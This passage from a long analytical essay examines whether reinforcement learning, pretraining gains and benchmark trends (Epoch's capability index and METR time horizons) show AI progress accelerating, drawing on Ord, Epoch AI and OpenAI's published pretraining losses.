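Further increases in reinforcement learning can still be worthwhile after that point. On Ord's figures, another tenfold increase gives the same improvement as making every answer about three times as long. If reinforcement learning already accounts for half of training compute, the increase adds 4.5 times the current training compute, while tripling answer length adds twice the current inference compute. The increase therefore takes less compute overall if the model will use more than 2.25 times as much compute for inference as for training. Ord notes that developers already spend more on running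 their models than on training them, so one more increase could well be worthwhile. A second tenfold increase would need ten times as much use to justify it.

Growth in overall compute also helps. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If training compute grew at the same rates, a 5.5-fold increase would take 15 to 19 months, and each later tenfold increase 20 to 25 months. Progress from reinforcement learning would then continue roughly as fast as budgets allow.

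Ord's estimate of how much further reinforcement learning can scale has grown slightly. In the original October 2025 web version of his essay, he expected cheap scaling to end after one more tenfold increase. In the paper, a month later, he allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold increase. In a 2026 forum discussion, he estimated that reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that, since GPT-4.5 had shown that developers could afford a training run of that size.

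### The falling price of a fixed capability

Ord worries that longer answers will be a lasting expense, because developers pay for training once but for inference with every use. Epoch AI replies that any given level of capability quickly gets cheaper. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell by less than the token count did, by a factor of about three over eight months, equivalent to about five a year.

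Epoch AI and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) both estimate that costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At those rates, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

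This reply works better for forecasting how soon falling prices could let a capability spread than for forecasting its first appearance. Falling prices don't make a capability cheap when it first appears, and Ord's concern is largely about the cost of staying at the frontier. Epoch AI accepts that these costs can be significant in the short run.

Spending per task can also rise because models are taking on bigger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) proposes counting an improvement as inference scaling only if it raises cost as a fraction of what a human would charge. Suppose one model spends $2 on work that a person would do for $100, and its successor spends $20 on work that a person would do for $1,000. Spending has risen tenfold, but the AI still costs 2% as much as the person. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that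 this ratio has not risen across successive frontier models on software tasks. That is good evidence against a growing economic burden so far, at least for similar work.

### Tasks beyond the reach of more inference

Ord's exchange rates are based on the assumption that more inference can eventually match more training. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning also enables tasks that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of inference, so the equivalent amount of inference for those tasks is infinite. A model learned to solve the Manufactoria puzzles after failing in all its initial attempts, which shows that this can happen in practice.

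However, Epoch AI concedes most of Ord's point about cost. Reinforcement learning enables these tasks largely by letting the model use longer outputs, so users still pay for the extra tokens. Epoch AI also agrees that when a model can solve a problem by thinking longer, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped newer models by training compute and release date and plotted their scores against the number of tokens they used. In every period, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, which supports the idea of a limit. Models with more training compute scored higher with the same number of tokens.

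His data also give a new estimate of the exchange rate between training and inference compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, one group of models needed about 1.6 million tokens, while models with ten times as much training compute needed about 111,000. He reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts give a factor of 14, close to the 15 that Jones found in Hex. If the same ratio held for another tenfold increase, 100 times as much training compute would reduce the inference needed by a factor of about 200, well below the 1,000 that Ord assumed. The groups contain different models from different developers, so they differ in more than training compute.

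The exchange rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day. The larger model had nine times as much training compute. It gained about five times as much as the smaller one from each extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of AI agents.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar limit in five models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. When the models added lists of numbers, their success rates fell exponentially towards a floor as the lists grew. According to the fitted curves, the 1.5-billion-parameter model keeps about 2% of its initial advantage over that floor at 100 numbers, and the 70-billion-parameter model keeps about 76%. On these simple tasks, larger models could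 solve more problems, but they didn't consistently use fewer tokens when they succeeded.

### Newer models at the same answer length

Ruiloba Portilla finds that newer models have kept scoring higher than older ones at the same number of tokens, so longer thinking is not the only remaining source of progress. The gain from each additional token shows no consistent trend, but the number of tokens that models can use productively has grown on most tests.

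This counts against Ord's suggestion that developers may be losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence. But it doesn't show that reinforcement learning scales better than he thought, because better pretraining, better data and distillation could all raise scores without longer answers. Epoch AI notes that models are rapidly getting better at reasoning without writing out their steps, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause.

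The data can't yet confirm or refute Ord's forecast either. In the 2026 discussion, he expected only a small slowdown that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He added that a benchmark that ignores cost might not show the problem, since developers could keep raising scores by spending more on inference.

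## Records of what went into frontier models

Developers rarely publish how much compute each training stage receives or how good their base models are, and the dispute between Ord and Epoch AI depends on both. Outsiders still have to estimate the compute. The evidence on base models improved a great deal in November 2026, when OpenAI published pretraining losses for its models going back to GPT-3.5.

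### Compute by stage

GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). No earlier GPT model had used less than its immediate predecessor. Epoch AI attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on scaling post-training (all training after pretraining) on a smaller model.

Suppose, for illustration, that pretraining a large model takes 100 units of compute. Pretraining a model with a fifth as many parameters on the same text takes 20 units. If the smaller model's reasoning training takes another 20, its total is 40. Giving the large model the same number of reasoning attempts, at the same length, would take another 100 units because every token takes five times as much compute, and its total would be 200. A developer that wants to try a lot of reasoning training therefore has good reason to start with a smaller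 model.

OpenAI has not published the size of either model or how it divided compute between stages, so the true figures could be quite different. The ranking still matters to forecasters, because anyone who assumed that each GPT model used more training compute than the last would have credited GPT-5's gains to an increase that probably never happened. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 probably wouldn't repeat it.

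DeepSeek disclosed enough about R1 for a rough estimate of reinforcement learning's share of training compute. The main run described earlier had about 5.3 million attempts. If they averaged 6,000 tokens, which fits the reported growth in length, the model wrote about 32 billion tokens. At 8N operations per token instead of 6N, that is equivalent to about 43 billion tokens of pretraining. Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta reportedly used for Llama 3 70B, would take about 350 times as much compute, so reinforcement learning's share would be near 0.3%. Its share of chip time was probably larger, because generating text one token at a time uses chips inefficiently.

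That estimate covers one run for a model released in January 2025, and later models may have spent a much larger share of their training compute on reinforcement learning. Six months later, xAI claimed to have run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at pretraining scale, which would make the share about half. OpenAI has not published how compute was split between pretraining and reinforcement learning for GPT-6 Astra.

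One hint about the trend comes from Scale AI, which sells training data and practice tasks to developers including Google DeepMind and Meta. Its head of product for agents told Kantrowitz, in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026), that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning by February 2026. He thought the share had probably been under a quarter six months earlier. These figures measure the work that developers buy from one company, not their use of compute. A supplier's workload will overstate the role of reinforcement learning, because pretraining text needs no labels, whereas somebody has to build a practice website before a model can learn to use it.

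### The loss of each base model

OpenAI's loss figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki's post of 22 November 2026. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which Hindustan Times says was held out of training. OpenAI chose code because it relies most on that measurement to judge its pretraining. GPT-2 and GPT-3 can't be compared fairly on this test, because their training text makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability.

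The text of the post gives rounded losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a loss of about 0.76 for an unnamed model that began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems. Journalists read three more values off the accompanying chart, and the one for GPT-6.2 Astra matches the unnamed model's. The text does not confirm the other two.

| Model | Date | Loss | Average probability of the right token | Source of the loss |
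|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% | OpenAI's text |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% | OpenAI's text |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.871 | 42% | Press reading of the chart |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% | Press reading of the chart |
| Unreleased model | By November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% | Press reading of the chart |

The probabilities are geometric averages calculated from the losses. Pachocki prefers to describe the models as compressors, because a program that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. A million tokens of this code would fit into about 179 kilobytes using GPT-3.5's predictions, and about 137 kilobytes using those of a model with a loss of 0.76.

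On these readings, the loss fell by 0.04 in the three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 and then by 0.11 in about eight months, a roughly thirteenfold increase in the yearly rate of decline.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on the chart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, and that pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says the same chart supports his long-held view that pretraining never stopped working and only became boring compared with reinforcement learning. Including GPT-4.5 makes the two readings easier to reconcile.

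### GPT-4.5 and the flat stretch

Mowshowitz makes an exception for GPT-4.5, which was larger than the models released around the same time. He notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. If so, OpenAI already had a clearly better base model in February 2025, then returned to weaker ones for GPT-5 and its immediate successors.

This makes the acceleration very sensitive to which models a forecaster compares. Suppose GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.85, an invented figure. The best loss so far would then have fallen by 0.06 between March 2023 and February 2025, and by another 0.09 by November 2026, or about 0.03 and 0.05 per year. The apparent acceleration would shrink from thirteenfold to less than twofold, even though the values for GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra stayed the same.

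Models can also become more efficient while their loss stays flat. A smaller model trained on more text can match a larger one's loss and use less compute per answer. Better training recipes can bring similar savings. A company with hundreds of millions of users may well prefer a cheaper model to one that predicts text slightly better.

Raschka would like to see the chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That version would help show whether pretraining research was going well, which the published chart can't. If the base models of 2025 reached the same loss as GPT-4 with much less compute, the research was going well and OpenAI used the benefit to reduce its costs. If they needed more compute, the research was going badly.

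### The unknown floor

Converting the losses into compute also requires knowing the floor, and OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't know the floor for its code.

The earlier Chinchilla example suggests how much this matters. There, a tenfold increase in compute removed about 30% of the loss above the floor. Suppose the same rule held for OpenAI's code, although code may well behave differently from web text. The measured falls in loss would then correspond to these increases in effective compute, which means compute adjusted for better recipes and data:

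| Assumed floor | GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 4x |
| 0.5 | 1.9x | 10x |
| 0.6 | 2.4x | 29x |

The second increase, over eight months, could be anywhere from fourfold to 29-fold. Fourfold would be unremarkable for a company that was building larger data centres and improving its training recipe at the same time, but 29-fold would be extraordinary.

The first column is more informative because its values stay low whatever the floor is. A roughly twofold increase is tiny for three years of pretraining research. Meta alone claimed a tenfold efficiency gain from nine months of work on its recipe. OpenAI probably made large efficiency gains too and used most of them to make its models smaller, which fits Epoch AI's account of GPT-5.

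Pachocki, by contrast, expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, with each small reduction bringing a larger leap in ability. That is plausible, since the last predictable parts of a text are presumably the hardest to predict. But it makes his theory hard to test, because a forecaster could take either a large or a small fall in loss as a sign of rapid progress.

### Tokenizers and test code

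OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for this change. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the average loss per token goes up even if the model is equally good.

If the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one cuts it into 950, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token gives a total penalty of 910. An equally good model using the new tokenizer would have a loss of 910 / 950, or about 0.96. GPT-5.4's loss of 0.871 gives a total penalty of 827, equivalent to a loss of 0.83 with the old tokenizer. Its improvement over GPT-4 would then be 0.08, twice what the chart shows.

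The figure of 950 is made up, but it is fairly clear that failing to correct for a change of tokenizer would make the years after GPT-4 look flatter than they were. This error would not explain the steep fall of 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

According to Mowshowitz, Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible because there is little held-out data. Random error alone is unlikely to have produced the fall. If penalties for single tokens were independent and had a standard deviation of 2, the average over 10,000 tokens would have a standard error of 0.02, well below 0.11. Every model is also tested on the same text, so much of the error cancels out when we compare them. But random error could matter for the 0.04 difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.4.

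Systematic errors are more worrying. A developer that puts more code into its pretraining mix will get a lower loss on code, even if the model becomes no better at anything else. Raschka cites the amount of code in the mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to make its models better at programming in 2026, so its chart may exaggerate their general improvement.

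The test snapshot may also contain code written by OpenAI's models, which later models trained on similar code would predict unusually well. Nothing published shows that this happened. A second loss series on ordinary prose would help check both possibilities, since neither more code in the training mix nor familiarity with machine-written code should lower loss on prose much.

### Release dates and the pace in 2026

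The chart places each model at its release or evaluation date, not when OpenAI finished pretraining it. The delay between the two can be long and can vary.

Suppose OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-5.4's base model six months before release, but evaluated the unreleased model only one month after pretraining it. The two models would be eight months apart on the chart, but their pretraining runs would have ended thirteen months apart, so the true rate of improvement would be about 40% lower than it looks. These delays are invented, but mixing release dates with evaluation dates will tend to steepen the end of the curve, because an unreleased model's evaluation date doesn't include the wait for release.

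Version numbers don't help much with dating the base models. GPT-5.3 was released as a coding model and a fast chat model but had no Thinking version, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*. OpenAI told customers that its Instant and Thinking models would develop at different speeds. Several releases can share a base model, and a new number may reflect only further reinforcement learning.

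In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the steep fall of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. This suggests that at least some of the fall is a one-time level shift. If OpenAI spent several years on research and new data centres and then used the results together in 2026, the next eight months may not bring another drop as large.

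Pachocki also gives a reason to expect a slope change. He thinks AI could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, much as OpenAI's models suddenly began to settle open problems in mathematics. He concedes that deep learning research relies more on experiments. An AI can check a proof without a data centre, but it needs large amounts of compute to test whether a pretraining idea works at scale, so advances would probably come more slowly than the comparison with mathematics suggests.

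The estimate of when OpenAI's models will reach a loss of 0.7, the top of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities, depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement. The unreleased model's loss is 0.032 above that level. Closing that gap would take a little over two months at the pace from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, about eight months at the rate of 0.05 a year from the GPT-4.5 example, and about two and a half years at the pace from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4. The slowest rate now looks unlikely, but the chart isn't enough to choose between the other two.

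### Microsoft's result on the same test

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, soon announced that the company's MAI-2 Base has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set. In the statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Suleyman described this as roughly similar to the loss of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft used the test set with OpenAI's permission, and its model has the same tokenizer, so the two companies' figures are directly comparable.

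*Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports training details that Microsoft has also disclosed for what is apparently the same model, here called MAI-Base-2. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion of them for each token. Its pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs in August and September 2026.

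These numbers allow a rough estimate of its pretraining compute. A GB200 GPU can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Over the whole run that gives

16,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 38 × 86,400 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

Real training runs achieve only part of the maximum. If the pretraining run achieved 15% to 40% of it, it used 2 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 30 to 90 times as much as Chinchilla's. No comparable figure is public for GPT-5.6 Sol, so we can't tell which company got more out of its compute.

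Microsoft instead compares its model with a Chinese one, claiming 4 to 12 times better pretraining efficiency in FLOP than DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, according to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. The efficiency of two models can differ by a factor of 4 on one test and 12 on another, so a forecaster who needs one number has to know which test it comes from.

MAI-2 also illustrates the delay between pretraining and release. Exame reports that it was still in post-training in mid-October, so dating its base model by a later product launch would place pretraining at least several weeks too late.

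Comparisons with other developers will be harder because they use different tokenizers and few have access to OpenAI's private code. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the total penalty by the length of the original text to remove the effect of how a tokenizer splits it. This doesn't correct for differences in training data, and developers would still need a test set that none of them had trained on.

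Pachocki wants comparable measurements because he proposes common limits on development. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example by finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. PYMNTS notes that he set no first limit or date. A limit on pretraining loss alone would also leave reasoning training unrestricted.

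### Does lower loss create new abilities?

Pachocki's larger claim is that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later stages elicit them. His history of OpenAI's models fits this. GPT-4 could already use a chain of thought productively, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models. By the time of the post, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

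The timing is suggestive, but the upgrade was not a controlled experiment. Besides a better base, the newer model probably had different reasoning training and more inference compute. Mowshowitz objects that everything about these models has been improving over time, so almost any measure of progress will correlate with almost any other. If OpenAI had plotted the size of its data centres instead of its losses, the mathematics results would also have come near the end of a steep rise.

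The flat stretch is a better test because the loss barely changed while abilities improved. GPT-5.2's base model predicted OpenAI's code about as well as GPT-4's base model did. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 52.9% of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 and 40.7% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, according to The Decoder. It also matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of the office tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's own test. GPT-4 was far below that level, and capability indices also kept rising during those years.

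Pachocki could reply that GPT-4's base model already contained the abilities and nobody yet knew how to elicit them. That may be true of some of them, but an ability that takes almost three years of research to elicit is of little use to a forecaster who wants to know what a model will do next year. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the Manufactoria puzzles, which a model learned to solve only through reinforcement learning.

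The two base models may not have been equally good starting points, even though their losses were equal. GPT-5.2's pretraining text may have contained far more worked reasoning than GPT-4's, which would help with later training without much improving predictions of company code. The experiments on mid-training found differences of this kind. If GPT-5.2's text did differ in this way, pretraining contributed to the progress of 2023 to 2025, but this measurement missed the contribution.

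Controlled experiments support a weaker version of Pachocki's claim. In the chess models of Shen and colleagues, a lower pretraining loss reliably led to better results after the same reinforcement learning. However, the models all learned from the same kind of text, and the gains from reinforcement learning came on top of what the loss predicted. So a better base model probably improves final performance, and the fall of 2026 probably helped OpenAI's models at mathematics, though it is unknown by how much.

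Predicting a specific ability from a specific loss is harder still. According to a summary by PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers point out that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart's vertical axis. Pachocki admits nearly the same thing, since he matched each ability to its loss only after seeing the model. He names no ability in his forecast for losses between 0.68 and 0.7, so almost any impressive result could seem to confirm the forecast.

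OpenAI could test the causal claim directly by giving its current reasoning training to two of its base models, say those with losses of 0.87 and 0.76, and comparing them on unsolved mathematics problems with the same inference compute. If the weaker base model also solved some of the problems after this training, that ability would be mostly due to the reasoning training.

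## Outside measurements of released models

Outsiders can rarely test a frontier base model, but they can test the released model and see whether scores have begun to rise faster. Two organisations have done this for long enough to show a trend. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task each model can complete. Both measures began rising faster in 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, but it is much harder to tell how much of the change came from reasoning training.

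### How the two measures work

No single benchmark can track several years of progress, because early models fail almost every question on a hard test and recent ones pass almost every question on an easy one. The ECI joins nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The method comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The predicted score is

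1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 140 would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, one at 160 would score 88%, and one at 170 would score 98%. A fitting program sets all the models' ECIs and the benchmarks' difficulties and steepnesses together to match the published scores. Two models can therefore be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, provided other models' scores link those benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

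A forum post, *General capability*, compares the ECI to IQ. The size of the ECI's intervals depends on modelling assumptions, so a rise from 150 to 160 is not necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. This is a serious objection to any claim of acceleration, because steady progress would appear to accelerate if the top of the scale were stretched. The objection matters less for a sudden jump between two models released a few months apart.

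METR's measure has a more natural unit. Its staff estimate how long a skilled person takes to complete each task, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it, then run the model on every task six times. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here t is the human time, b is the steepness, and H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With H at eight hours and b at 1, a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

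Marcus and Ernest Davis call the vertical axis arbitrary in their post *The latest AI scaling graph*. They argue that one could assemble a set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another set that takes them 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. METR agrees that a horizon applies only to the kind of task tested, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its follow-up work found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different absolute horizons. The objection therefore weakens claims such as "AI can do two-hour tasks" more than it weakens estimates of the growth rate, although the choice of tasks affects the growth rate too.

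### How much faster

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the doubling time of the horizon again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these figures:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

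The new tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2024 by almost a fifth. They lowered the horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. The trend in the last row also looks steep because it starts from a low point after a flat stretch. On the new tasks, GPT-4's horizon hardly changed between March and November 2023.

METR later corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take them eight hours or more.

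A November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and described these capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays press coverage reporting that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days), or about tenfold a year. This doubling time is longer than the 89 days in the January table, but the tasks and models have changed, so the difference doesn't establish a slowdown.

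The ECI shows a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the best score at each date up to December 2025. The slope rises from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. The fit uses only 17 record-setting models, and the 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1. Still, the two connected lines beat a single straight line in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity.

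With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

### The date of the break

The two connected lines bend at 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. The 90% interval for that date, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before the release. Something other than reasoning models therefore seems to have started the acceleration.

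However, two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump, and scores jumped in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day. In Epoch AI's newer data, they scored 135.8 and 136.6. The previous best was 130, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So o1-preview alone raised the best score by 5.8 points, compared with 3.8 in the fifteen months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

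The separate lines that Epoch AI later fitted to reasoning and non-reasoning models show how a jump would distort the estimated date of the bend. On the day of the release, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at 132.6. If the reasoning line is extended backwards, it crosses the other in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model was on sale. A fit that forces the lines to meet would therefore tend to put the bend too early, even if nothing had changed before September.

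The older dataset also lists only one version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The newer dataset separates the May version, which scored 127.2, from a September version, which scored 132.7. If the analysis used the May date for the higher score, it dated some of Google's progress months too early.

METR's time horizon data suggest a later date. Epoch AI's analysis of them finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024, a month after o1-preview was released.

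### How much credit reasoning training deserves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides a more direct test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. It used four measures of capability, which were the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The lines differed in both level and slope, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

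WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on these conditions. If so, WeirdML works like a control group, and its steady trend is evidence that reasoning training caused the acceleration elsewhere. But there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

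Epoch AI also found that several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the separate lines. It acknowledges that more inference compute, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other.

The strongest reason for doubt is that progress also sped up among non-reasoning models. Their best ECI score rose by 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024 (about 1 point a year), then by 10 points between April 2024 and February 2025 (about 11 points a year). GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, scored a point higher than the reasoning model o1-mini. On METR's original tasks, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview, although the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

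The contrast is probably exaggerated because it comes from choosing a dividing line after seeing the data. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, and at the bottom of its 90% interval, the early pace would be about 6 points a year instead of 1. Some of the later models may have had substantial reinforcement learning without being sold as reasoning models, in which case the label captures only part of the effect. Better data and larger pretraining runs could also have contributed.

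Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so there is no later group of non-reasoning models for comparison. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, and GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast chat model released two weeks later, scored 143.6. Instant's score is only 6 points above GPT-4.5's, a gain of about 5 points a year. If Instant does little reasoning, this suggests that non-reasoning models have kept improving at close to their earlier pace. Instant may also be a smaller model than GPT-5.5, in which case the 15-point gap between them may overstate what reasoning contributes.

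Reasoning training therefore probably explains most of the jump in September 2024 and much of the pace since then. It can't explain all of the acceleration unless non-reasoning models also benefited from it without outsiders knowing.

### The index and OpenAI's losses

If pretraining loss determined a model's ability, the ECI should have risen slowly while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and quickly when it fell in 2026. Microsoft's comparison of its own base model with GPT-5.6 Sol's, described earlier, implies a loss of roughly 0.82 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Combining the losses with Epoch AI's scores gives:

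| Models compared | Time between releases | Fall in loss | Rise in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 | 36 months | 0.04 | 30.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 months | about 0.05 | 4.6 points |

The loss fell about eleven times as fast in the second period, while the ECI rose only slightly faster, at 13 points a year instead of 10. The best score from any developer has also risen at a steady pace. GPT-6 Astra reached about 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year since GPT-5 and well within the range Epoch AI's trend predicted for that date.

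One possible explanation is that the benchmarks are running out of hard questions. On the invented benchmark above, going from 140 to 150 adds 38 percentage points, but going from 160 to 170 adds only 10, and a few faulty questions could hide much of that. Epoch AI's scores have also become less certain, which fits this explanation. The 90% interval is about 2 points wide for GPT-5.1 and about 6 for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026. Part of the difference is because Epoch AI pins the scale at GPT-5, which makes scores near 150 look more certain. Saturation makes an acceleration harder to detect, but it doesn't show that one took place.

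Another possibility is that pretraining sped up just as reasoning training slowed down. Ord's argument about the end of cheap scaling suggests this. Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, and *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, likewise suggest that the faster pace since 2024 may be temporary. Total gains could then stay steady while their source changed substantially, but nobody has published the compute figures that would confirm this.

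Delay explains part of the mismatch, because Epoch AI's September data came too early to include GPT-6.2 Astra, the named model with the lowest loss. But it can't explain the fall of about 0.05 by July, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale by then and Epoch AI had tested it.

The mismatch may also arise because OpenAI measures its loss only on code, which could misrepresent general progress in both the flat years and the steep year.

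A score for GPT-6.2 Astra would help distinguish between these explanations. Epoch AI's trend predicts about 169 for a record-setting model in late November 2026, with a 90% range of 165 to 175. A score well above 175 would suggest that the pretraining gains had taken time to reach users, while one near 169 would suggest that the fall in loss matters less than OpenAI believes, or that the index can no longer measure such gains.

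### The acceleration inside Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and found signs of another acceleration. Progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

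Readers can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier pace used as the baseline may have been unusually slow.

The result depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be explained by a one-time step from Claude Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but he argues that the internal models rule this out.

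About a quarter of Anthropic's gain also went to closing an existing gap with the leader. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.5 points between November 2025 and June 2026, from 3 points behind the leader to first place. One company's progress can accelerate while the best score in the industry stays on its old trend.

### Thinking budgets, harnesses and cheating

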